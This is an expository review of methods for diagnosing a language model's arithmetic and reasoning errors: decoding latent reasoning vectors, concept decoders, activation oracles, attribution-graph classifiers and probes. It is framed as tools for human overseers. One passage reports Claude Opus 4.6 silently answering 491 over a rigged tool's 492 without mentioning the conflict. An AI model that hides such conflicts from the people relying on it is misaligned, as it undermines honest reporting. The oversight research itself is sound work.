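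If several methods fit a student's answer, PIXIE also compares them with the steps the student typed in. If that doesn't settle it, the student has to redo the problem and show more steps. As a last resort, the program displays the methods that still fit, and the student says whether any of them resembles what they did. This at least checks whether a rule that fits the answers also describes the student's thinking. Students often said no, which is one reason Moore and Sleeman wanted the displayed steps to match each student's style of working.

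Even complete written working can be ambiguous. Many pupils who work out 5003 − 86 add ten to the 3, change each zero to 10, reduce the 5 to 4, and then go back and reduce each 10 to 9. VanLehn describes two procedures that produce exactly these marks in the same order:

- The pupil treats each zero as a new borrowing problem. To take one from the tens, they must first borrow for the tens, and to do that they must first borrow for the hundreds. They keep track of the unfinished steps and complete them in reverse order.
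- The pupil has no unfinished steps to remember. They move left, changing zeros to 10 until they reach a digit that isn't zero, and then move right again, reducing each digit by one.

VanLehn argues that pupils use the procedure with unfinished steps. In his theory, pupils learn at most one new either-or choice per lesson. This procedure needs only one (whether the digit is zero), while the left-and-right procedure needs two. The argument is reasonable if the theory is correct, but nothing on the pupil's page supports one procedure over the other.

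VanLehn (1985), in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, makes the problem more general. A researcher can almost always rewrite a program that simulates someone's problem solving for a completely different mental architecture without making its predictions less accurate. Even a version in the programming language Pascal would work, though nobody thinks the mind runs Pascal. VanLehn's solution was to simulate how pupils learn the procedure, so that the researcher has to derive the program from the lessons and can't just choose one that fits the answers. Subtraction has only about ten lessons that introduce new material. A similar derivation for a language model would have to start from its training data, which is vastly larger and has no such orderly sequence.

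Language models make the error in the 3 − 8 example. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) finds that when the result should be negative, models often give the right number without the minus sign. Probes trained on the final-layer hidden states of three small, now old models, including Llama-3.1-8B, distinguished positive from negative results almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the models represent the sign internally but fail to include it in the answer.

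The probes' success doesn't show which procedure the models follow. A model that swaps the numbers must also represent which one is larger, and that is enough to determine the sign. The probes could therefore succeed whether the model calculates 8 − 3 or calculates −5 and drops the minus sign. Telling these apart would require following the calculation through the model's layers.

### When there is no single procedure

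People who diagnose a model from its answers usually assume that it follows a procedure they can find. Some language models seem to do arithmetic by combining many rough heuristics, each of which makes certain answers more likely. A bug library describes errors as changes to a correct procedure, so it is badly suited to describing such a model, which may have no single correct procedure to change.

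A rule inferred from the model's answers could still predict its answers over a limited range of questions. But exceptions would keep appearing as the overseer asked more questions, and each would add another condition to the rule. If the rule keeps getting longer but predicts new answers no better, it probably only summarizes the errors already seen.

Such a summary can still show users which questions the model tends to get wrong, but it is little help in repairing the model. Llama answers 9.11 when the influences towards that answer outweigh those towards 9.8, and it would give the same answer whether the difference came from one strong influence or ten weak ones.

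## Decoding the hidden steps behind right and wrong answers

Two procedures that give identical answers can still produce different intermediate results, so reading those results inside the model may help tell the procedures apart. Latent reasoning models suit this approach because they reason through a few hidden vectors between the question and the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded these vectors in two such models, Coconut and CODI, and compared right answers with wrong ones.

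### Coconut and CODI

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's versions, Coconut and CODI each feed their final hidden state back in as the next input six times. A marker then ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer. (CODI first passes each state through a small trained network.)

Coconut starts with a model that writes down its steps and gradually replaces them with hidden vectors during training. CODI trains a model to solve problems both with written steps and with hidden vectors, and pushes the hidden states just before the answer to match across the two. Both methods need gold traces, the correct intermediate steps for each training problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied each method to GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, both very small models by current standards. The trained models solved between 33% and 56% of the school arithmetic problems, leaving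 many wrong answers to examine.

Besides the arithmetic dataset, GSM8k-Aug, the study used two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A typical puzzle states that Max is a vumpus, that each vumpus is a brimpus and so on, and asks whether Max is wooden. Before decoding anything, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. The puzzle answers almost never changed, even with no hidden vectors, whereas models that wrote out their steps needed 47–98% of those steps to reach the same answer. Decoding the vectors would therefore have revealed little about how the models solved the puzzles. PrOntoQA also has a shortcut that gets every answer right, which is to choose, at each fork, the category that the prompt mentions most.

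On arithmetic, the models needed 23–69% of their reasoning before their answers stopped changing, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the reasoning only for this dataset. Even on arithmetic, latent reasoning doesn't always help much. In a separate test, they trained single models to answer either directly or after latent reasoning. Latent reasoning improved arithmetic accuracy by 6 points for CODI on GPT-2, but by less than a point or not at all for the other three combinations of method and model.

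### Searching for the correct steps

The first method projects each hidden vector onto the vocabulary and searches the ten top-ranked tokens for a known gold trace. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

The search works backwards from the answer, 70. It must find 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and in Coconut on GPT-2 it finds 30 in the second vector and 40 in the fifth. It then looks for the numbers that produced each of these, and finds 3 and 10 in the first vector and 5 and 8 in the fourth. The search succeeds because the whole trace is present in the right order. A looser version can also take starting numbers from the question, so it only has to find 30 and 40.

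With the looser version, the search found a gold trace behind 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and behind 24–36% of wrong ones. Coconut on GPT-2 had the 93% figure, which fell to 65% when the search couldn't use the question's numbers. The other three models dropped to 8–17%. They seem to store intermediate results but not the question's numbers, at least not in a form that vocabulary projection can decode.

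A list of ten tokens per vector could match many traces by chance. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took five random traces of the same length from other problems, and at least one of them matched in only 2–8% of cases. This shows that most random traces don't match, but they usually contain numbers unrelated to the question, so the control is easy to pass. A stricter control would combine the question's own numbers wrongly, for example by multiplying the 10 minutes by the 8 sudokus. The result, 80, is among the top ten tokens of the fourth vector in Carmen's problem.

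### Why the search does worse on wrong answers

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude, plausibly, that when these models solve problems correctly, they mostly use the expected steps. The lower figure for wrong answers is weaker evidence about whether wrong answers are harder to interpret. The search looks only for the correct steps, so it will miss any other route a model took, even if the model's vectors show that route clearly.

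The search can always start when the model's answer is correct, but when the answer is wrong, it can start only if the correct number is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, which was true in about half of cases. The table gives Dilgren and Wiegreffe's separate figures for the two GPT-2 models. The last row is calculated from the others, assuming that their percentages cover all wrong answers.

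| | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a gold trace | 93% | 71% |
| Wrong answers with a gold trace | 36% | 24% |
| Wrong answers where the search could start | 47% | 50% |
| Gold trace found, counting only wrong answers where the search could start | 77% | 48% |

On this count, the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 57 points to 16 for Coconut and from 47 to 23 for CODI. The comparison now favours wrong answers somewhat, because it keeps only those where the model ranked the correct number fairly high. Problem length may explain some of the remaining gap. Among correct answers, the search succeeded for Coconut on 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones, and wrong answers probably come more often from long problems.

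The search can find the gold trace behind a wrong answer even when the model didn't follow it. In one problem, Bailey gets a $5 weekly allowance for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she started with. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140. Its second vector decodes to 40 and its fifth to 140, so it apparently calculated the allowance correctly and then added it to the 100 instead of subtracting it. The search still counts the gold trace as found because 60 ranks sixth at the answer position, but the 140 is much more useful for diagnosis.

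The search can also miss correct reasoning. In a problem about crabs, the gold trace adds 36 and 40, then adds 46, but Coconut added all three in one step, so the intermediate result 76 never appeared. In another problem, the model seems to have stored 30% as "30" where the gold trace had 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are.

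### Proposing steps and testing them

The second method, forward chaining, doesn't need a gold trace. For each vector, it takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. These add, subtract, multiply or divide two or three numbers taken from the question, the results of earlier vectors or other numbers decoded nearby. The method then changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should if the proposed calculation is correct.

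In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, his friend Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. CODI on Llama correctly gave the total as 390. Its third vector decodes to 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The table shows how changing the question helped distinguish between these two calculations.

| Change to the question | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 | Decoded result |
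|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 = 17 fits all three rows. Forward chaining then verified 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390. The method joins such steps into a trace by working back from the final answer. It counts the trace as verified if every step passes enough of its three tests.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this on 460 problems. In the best case, Coconut on GPT-2, they found a verified trace behind 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two and 67% with all three. The figures for wrong answers were up to 62 points lower. The 93% is generous because the mistaken calculation 5 + 22 − 10 also passes one test. But requiring all three is too strict if the model miscalculates on a changed question, and Ali's correct trace failed that standard because its last step passed only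 two. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama lowered the share of answers with a verified trace by up to 49 points, while CODI's share changed by at most 8.

Since forward chaining doesn't require the right answer, an overseer could use a missing trace as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Explaining the error is harder. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the models skip steps when they go wrong and are then more likely to miscalculate. Studies of circuits report a similar gap between right and wrong answers, but at least part of the gap in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results comes from the method, because forward chaining generates only calculations with correct results. It can describe Bailey's error, since 100 + 40 is 140 and only the choice of operation was wrong, but not a step in which the model chose the right operation and got the wrong result.

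In one of the changed questions about Ali, the model made an addition error. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals, the third vector decoded correctly to 16. The fifth, which should have held 22 + 16 = 38, decoded to 40, and the model answered 400 instead of 380. Anyone reading the vectors can see the error, but forward chaining would look for a correct calculation that gives 40, and no correct operation on 22 and 16 does.

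### Adding faulty operations

One way to close this gap would be to add known bugs to the list of operations, so that forward chaining could generate faulty subtractions as well as correct ones. Tutoring programs use mal-rules in much the same way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not test this proposal, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a baker makes 52 rolls, sells 17 and bakes 20 more. The correct steps are 52 − 17 = 35 and 35 + 20 = 55, but the model answers 65 and one of its vectors decodes to 45. No correct calculation with 52, 17 and 20 gives 45, so forward chaining finds no candidate for this step unless another decoded number happens to fit. If the list included bugs, it would find at least two. A model would get 45 if it subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, or if it borrowed a ten for the units without taking it from the tens. Changing the numbers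 in the question would distinguish between these bugs.

| Change to the question | Correct subtraction | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 17 becomes 18 | 34 | 46 | 44 |
| 52 becomes 53 | 36 | 44 | 46 |
| 52 becomes 58 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

If the decoded number rises to 46 when the baker sells one more roll, the model is probably subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Changing 52 to 58 would not test this, because the subtraction would no longer require borrowing. If the decoded number is correct in every changed question, the 45 was more likely a slip, and no faulty operation should match the decoded numbers.

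A longer list of operations would also produce more chance matches. Researchers could measure this by running the enlarged list on correct answers, where bugs should rarely fit better than ordinary arithmetic, and by testing a set of made-up bugs that no pupil or model is known to have. The figure for wrong answers would be more convincing if it rose when the real bugs were added but not when the made-up ones were.

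The method would still work only on a narrow kind of problem. Vocabulary projection reads single tokens, so each number must fit in one token. The numbers must also all differ, so it is clear which one to change. Each step must depend on something in the question and use one of a few known operations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that even their positive results may come from training on gold traces, which encourages a model to store human-readable steps. A model that learned latent reasoning another way might store nothing that vocabulary projection can read.

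### Whether the model uses the decoded numbers

Forward chaining, like a probe, can show that a vector holds the result of 22 − 5, but not that the model uses that result. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the vector while keeping the question the same.

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, did this with a CODI model built on the same Llama model. They used word problems from 20 templates with small numbers. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each member recruits 2 more, so the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The third vector held the result of the first step and the fifth held the result of the second, just as they held 17 and 39 in Ali's problem.

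Replacing either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while an average from problems with different results lowered it. When the researchers put a different second result into the fifth vector, the model gave the matching answer much more often than after a random replacement, though still not very often. When they blurred the numbers in the question, the model could hardly answer. Restoring the original vectors then raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The vectors therefore affect the answer, but the model also gets a lot of information directly from the question.

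Their most interesting result for diagnosis is that the correct intermediate results stayed highly probable in the vectors even when the final answer was wrong. The error in these problems therefore often seems to happen after the first two steps, which fits poorly with the suggestion that a model skips steps when it goes wrong. Both may be true, since the templates are simple and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems give a model many more chances to misread the question. An overseer could learn more about errors on the templates from the exact wrong answers. An answer of 16 for the team's size would suggest that the model left out the last addition, while 23 would suggest that it did that addition incorrectly.

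Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to rely on decoding alone in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained a GPT-2 control model that used fixed learned tokens instead of the fed-back vectors. Correct intermediate results were easier to decode from this control than from CODI, although the control solved only 26% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 42% for CODI. Decodable steps are therefore not specific to latent reasoning, and they don't guarantee correct answers.

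When Aswal and colleagues removed the hidden vectors, Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 36% to 8% and CODI's from 42% to 26%. But a version of Coconut trained on the stages in a partly shuffled order improved from 31% to 39%. The vectors lowered that model's accuracy overall, so they would be a natural place to look for errors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes a more favourable view, describing the vectors as faithful representations of reasoning steps and reporting that adjusting them improves accuracy. The two views are compatible if how much a model relies on its vectors varies with the task and the training, as Aswal and colleagues found.

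### Descriptions in ordinary language

Several newer methods train a language model to describe another model's hidden states in words, which could remove the restriction to single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests such methods on intermediate concepts that take several tokens to write. The methods also apply to ordinary language models, including the one that compares 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly.

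Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a two-part system. An encoder reduces the model's hidden state at each token to 16 active concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then answers questions about the model from those concepts alone. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to the question. A person can also check which concepts were active when the decoder gave an answer.

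The researchers gave the model decimal comparisons of the kind it often gets wrong, such as 9.11 against 9.9, and asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was processing. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meng and colleagues, in which suppressing neurons related to dates corrected such errors.

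That earlier intervention is better evidence than the decoder's answers. The question didn't allow the decoder to give an explanation about numbers, and the 90% has no matching figure for comparisons that the model got right. If 9.11 activates date concepts whether or not the model answers correctly, those concepts can't by themselves explain why it sometimes fails.

Sandoval's pairs also count against the simplest version of the idea, that the model compares the numbers as dates. Comparing them as dates, with the month first, would make 8.12 larger than 8.7, as would reading the digits after the point as whole numbers, but Llama gets that pair right. Dates may still push the model towards the wrong answer, even if it doesn't follow this rule. Pairs such as 9.8 and 9.75 would help to test this, since 75 is neither a day nor a number of minutes.

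An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, which are inserted into its input alongside the question (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). It does not need a dictionary of concepts. The wording of the question can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle received hidden states from a model that was recommending whether to walk or drive. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive. Guessing between the two options would get 8 right on average, so even the better result is weak evidence that the oracle was reading the answer from the hidden states.

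An oracle can also be right without reading the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the hidden states and answers from that text, as any model given the text could. Its answer then reflects its own reasoning, which may be unrelated to the first model's.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and a second to rebuild the hidden state from that description. The first model received a higher reward when its description led to a more accurate reconstruction. In the models they evaluated, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the hidden states.

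Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that result. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the earlier 491 had more influence on the answer than the tool's 492. Such descriptions are useful as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often include false details about the text the model has read, although the general themes are more reliable.

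A description that allows a good reconstruction of a hidden state may still explain it poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, whose system's descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple probes classified the same hidden states better than the system did. Training a natural language autoencoder also encourages it to describe the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both of the autoencoder's models first learn from hidden states paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

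None of these results compares how accurate the descriptions are when the model answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) separates right answers from wrong ones, but only for the oracle's answers about the other model.

Wrong answers would make an especially good test for text inversion, where a reader recovers the question and solves it instead of reading the model's own result. In the changed version of Ali's problem, the correct total was 38 but the vector decoded to 40. A reader that inverts the text would give 38, while one that reads the model's result should give 40. Both would give 39 on the original question, so testing descriptions only where the model is right can't distinguish them.

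## Finding the faulty step from the model's computation graph

A decoded number shows what a model holds at one point, but little about the computation around it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method intended to recognise faulty steps from the computation itself. CRV builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes, and a classifier learns to distinguish the graphs of wrong steps from those of right ones. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool because it needs far too much computation to check a model in everyday use.

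### From a written step to an error score

The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 layers and put it in place of that layer's feed-forward network. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at any token.

They then built a graph at the last token of each written step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Each edge has a weight for how much one node contributes to another. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, who applied the method to computer code, give a formula for this weight. Simplified, it is

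weight from i to j = activation of i × overlap between the direction i writes and the direction j reads

Both directions are in the running vector that the layers add to. The calculation treats the attention pattern as fixed, so the graph can't show why attention heads used some earlier tokens and not others. This limitation could matter for the 9.11 error, which Sandoval fixed by changing the output of attention heads.

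Next, Zhao and colleagues pruned each graph to the parts that most influenced the output and summarised it as a fixed list of numbers. Some are overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's certainty about the next token. Others describe how strongly the features activate and in which layers. The rest describe the connections, such as how dense they are and how short the paths are from the prompt to the output.

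Finally, they trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether a step was wrong. This required labelled steps. For arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) expressions, they kept a step only if a larger Llama model and a program gave it the same label. For GSM8K school word problems, they used the larger model's labels alone. They also discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation that uses a wrong number. People who checked about 700 of the Boolean and arithmetic steps agreed with the larger model's labels on 84% and with one another on 87%. Most disagreements concerned steps after an error.

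### Results and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 50% for guessing. CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks, with the largest margins on Boolean expressions and arithmetic. The best baselines used only the model's scores for the next token.

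A high AUROC can still mean a great many false alarms when errors are rare. Take 10,000 arithmetic steps. At the error rate in the researchers' data, 1.2%, 120 of them are wrong and 9,880 are right. A threshold that catches 95% of the errors, or 114, also flags 37.1% of the right steps, or about 3,660. That is 32 false alarms for each error caught. In general,

false alarms per error caught = (false-alarm rate × share of right steps) / (share of errors caught × share of wrong steps)

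The last two rows of the table apply this formula to CRV and to flagging steps at random.

| | Arithmetic | Boolean | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CRV | 92.5% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
| AUROC, best baseline | 76.5% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Steps that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Right steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 37.1% | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| False alarms per error caught, CRV | 32 | about 400 | 12 |
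| False alarms per error caught, at random | 82 | about 500 | 14 |

On word problems, CRV would be only slightly better than flagging steps at random for an overseer who wanted to catch nearly every error. The Boolean figures are rough because 0.2% is rounded and the test set contained only about 50 errors.

A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. PR-AUC, which takes all thresholds into account, was 0.289 for arithmetic and 0.143 for word problems, compared with 0.012 and 0.066 for guessing. CRV could therefore help an overseer choose which arithmetic steps to check first, but the overseer couldn't assume the rest were correct.

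### Weak transfer between tasks

A CRV classifier trained on one task mostly didn't work on another, which is evidence against a general signature of faulty reasoning. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0% on word problems, below the best baseline, which needs no training. After training on Boolean expressions, it scored 44.4% on word problems, worse than guessing. It transferred better between arithmetic and Boolean expressions, scoring 62–70%.

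A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and word problems, but scored more than ten points lower on Boolean expressions. One classifier can evidently learn several patterns of error, but it needs examples of each.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures on different tasks produce different computational patterns. That may be true, but the tasks also differ in format, and the same mistake could produce a different graph in a sentence than in an expression. A study of computer code by He and colleagues supports this possibility. They gave a small Gemma model equivalent programming tasks in three languages and scored each line it wrote. AUROC was 68–80% when they trained and tested the classifier on the same language, and 53–62% when the languages differed. They call this robust generalisation, but the cross-language scores are much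 closer to guessing than to the same-language scores.

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different method, which looks for the first wrong step by tracking how the hidden states change from step to step. The detector did well on data like its training data but much worse when the model or dataset changed. A second version still worked after such changes, but it needed information about which steps were correct, which an overseer would not have.

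For an overseer, this means collecting labelled errors for each new kind of task, including research problems whose answers are hard to check.

### Detecting an error without explaining it

The classifier receives the number of active features and their average strength, but not what they represent. It could therefore give the same score to a step that multiplies too early and one that adds 14 and 7 to get 22, although the two errors need different explanations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future classifiers use the features' meanings.

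Even the connections in the graph contributed fairly little. On arithmetic, leaving out the numbers that describe them lowered AUROC only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Leaving out the numbers on how strongly features activate and influence the output instead lowered it to 88.3%.

Where the graph is built is a bigger problem for diagnosis. By the last token of a step, the model has already written the mistake, so the graph traces how the model chooses what to write next, not how it chose the wrong operation. When the researchers instead built the graph just before the step began, AUROC fell to 86.0% on arithmetic and 68.7% on Boolean expressions, and stayed at about 70% on word problems. The graph therefore contains some sign of an error before the step begins, although part of this signal may reflect that some steps are harder than others.

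Zhao and colleagues think the later graph works better because it contains the full trace of the faulty computation. It may instead work better because the model processes a wrong statement differently once it is in the text, whoever wrote it. Inserting wrong steps written by another model would test this. If CRV flagged those steps equally well, it would be detecting how the model processes wrong text more than a fault in the computation that produced it.

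In other studies too, graph shape separates right answers from wrong ones better than it separates kinds of error. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and finds that the graphs of wrong answers are shallower, sparser and more fragmented than those of correct ones. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) covers 57 failures in instruction following, programming and mathematics, with detailed graphs for 23 of them. No single structural feature divided the failures into clear categories.

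### Silencing a multiplication feature

To explain an error, a person has to examine individual features in the graph. Zhao and colleagues did this for the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98 and added 7, getting 105. It should have added 14 and 7 before multiplying by 7, which gives 147.

CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the classifier's most important inputs pointed to an unusually strong activation in a late layer. In the graph, the researchers found a last-layer feature they associated with multiplication. They set it to zero and reran the model from that point. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and finished with 147.

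This is good evidence that the feature contributed to this mistake, but it doesn't explain why the feature was active too early. Only two operations remained after the first step, adding 7 and multiplying by 7, so anything that discouraged multiplication would have favoured the right answer. The feature is also in the last layer, so close to the output that turning it off may do little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely.

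A good control would be 7 × (5 + 9) + 7, whose correct answer is 105. If silencing the feature made the model add the final 7 before multiplying, the intervention would be blocking multiplication in general rather than correcting how the model handles brackets.

The repair doesn't identify a bug either, because two different procedures would give 105. After evaluating the innermost brackets, the model may ignore the remaining ones and multiply before adding, or it may work from left to right. The expression ((5 + 9) + 7) × 7 would distinguish them, because multiplying first gives 14 + 49 = 63, while working from left to right gives the correct answer, 147.

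In another case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 by subtracting 41 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct −41. In code, He and colleagues report one similar success, where silencing a feature corrected a faulty update in a search program. These are selected examples, reported without a success rate. Zhao and colleagues take their examples as evidence that the structural signatures are involved in causing errors, but correcting errors by changing individual features doesn't show that a graph's density or path lengths cause them.

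### Why other probes score much higher

Zhao and colleagues also trained two ordinary probes as baselines, on the average of the hidden states in each step. These scored only 53–56% on the three tasks. Several other studies report much better results for probes, partly because their probes had an easier task.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had a small Gemma model add three-digit numbers and used probes to read its hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Most of the probes predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right. However, the researchers tested one narrow kind of error, knew exactly where to look for it, and balanced the data so that about half the answers were wrong. On Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic steps, a detector could be 98.8% accurate by calling every step correct, but it would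 find no errors.

Unlike CRV, the probes transferred well. After training on plain sums, they were about 85% accurate on word-problem steps that the model had written as equations. These steps contained the same kind of calculation, and the probes read them at the same token, so a detector may transfer well when the type of error and its position stay the same.

One of these detectors flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones in a roughly balanced set of 685, which implies that it caught about half the errors and flagged about 6% of the correct steps. If those rates held where only 1.2% of steps are wrong, it would raise about ten false alarms for each error caught, instead of one for every eight errors caught.

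Sun and colleagues also trained separate probes to predict the digit the model would write and the correct digit. Both digits were often readable in the later layers, even when the model was about to answer wrongly. Predicting the model's digit is more useful for diagnosis than an error score because it shows part of what the wrong answer will be. However, asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 12% of the errors.

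Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead trained a probe to predict whether the final answer to a competition mathematics problem was wrong. The probe read the last token of the whole solution and reached an AUROC of about 95% on a small Qwen model and 81% on the Llama model that Zhao and colleagues studied. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so the balance of the data can't explain these figures. But a probe can do well on this task by recognising hard problems, without detecting anything wrong in a particular solution.

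Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions still got higher error scores, but the differences were much smaller. If the scores were normally distributed, these differences would correspond to an AUROC of about 65% for the small Qwen model and 69% for Llama. Four attempts to use the probe's signal to repair wrong answers brought little or no improvement.

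*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to Zhao and colleagues' own. Its probe was used to detect wrong steps in GSM8K solutions by Qwen3-8B, where about 6% of the steps were wrong. It reached a PR-AUC of 0.673, against 0.143 for CRV and 0.086 for Zhao and colleagues' better probe. It took input from every token of a step and every layer of the model, and was trained on about 32,000 labelled solutions. The two studies used different models and labels, and Ni and colleagues appear to have kept the steps after a first error, which may be easier to recognise. Still, the gap is so large that Zhao and colleagues' probes were probably weak.

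Averaging the hidden states explains some of the probes' weakness. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of 3 to 6 points from replacing the average with another summary of each step, using the same labels. Stronger evidence is that the probes for Boolean expressions and word problems worked best on layer 0, before the model has done any processing. An average at that layer reflects little more than which tokens the step contains. CRV's lead over these probes is therefore poor evidence that attribution graphs contain information that hidden states lack. A fair test would run a probe like Ni and colleagues' on the same steps as CRV.

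Recognising a wrong solution is also easier than finding the step that made it wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks on hard mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They defined the decisive step as the one after which sampled continuations never again reached the right answer more than 10% of the time, and located it by resampling, much as Du and colleagues measured a step's advantage.

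Their probe for wrong answers had an AUROC of 81%, only a few points above a classifier that used features of the text alone. On the larger model, at a cutoff of 50%, the probe missed 81% of the wrong solutions that had a decisive step and 47% of the ones that the model could still have rescued at every point tested.

Another probe, trained on the smaller model to pick out the decisive step, came within two steps of it 46% of the time. A rule that always chose the same relative position in the solution did slightly better, and no single probe beat it in ten runs. An average of five probes narrowly beat it under one of two training settings. The labels came from only 4 to 16 samples at each point, so they may have been too noisy to show what the probes could do.

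A search that resampled from selected points came within two steps of the faulty step in 80% of cases, after testing about seven points per solution. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same samples that had defined the faulty step. Still, an overseer who can resample has better reason to rely on this search than on any of these probes.

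## Tracing errors to competing mechanisms inside the model

Researchers have traced a few kinds of error to particular components or to a simple internal rule, mostly in small models and on tasks simple enough that they could generate thousands of examples.

### Reliable attention heads that other components outweigh

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to close the parentheses in a line of code. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to several with about 7 billion. After "print(str(str(454", for example, a model should write three closing parentheses, which it can do with a single token. All seven models were almost perfect when the line needed one or two closing parentheses. When it needed four, the GPT-2 models failed every time and Llama2-7b failed 99% of the time.

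The researchers applied vocabulary projection to each attention head's output and counted the head as correct if it scored the right token highest among the four possible closing tokens. They then ranked the heads by how many of the four task versions each got right at least 70% of the time. They broke ties with an F1 score, which is high if a head promotes a token whenever that token is right and seldom promotes it otherwise.

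Most of the heads that reached 70% accuracy did so on only one version of the task. But one head in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b was almost always right on all four versions, while the full model averaged 96%. Most components raised the scores of several closing tokens at once, including wrong ones. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models have sound mechanisms for the task but make errors when unreliable components outweigh them.

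They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. The last column gives the results after boosting up to 60 heads, though ten were enough for most models.

| Model | Three parentheses, before | Four parentheses, before | Four parentheses, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | little change |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | about 100% |
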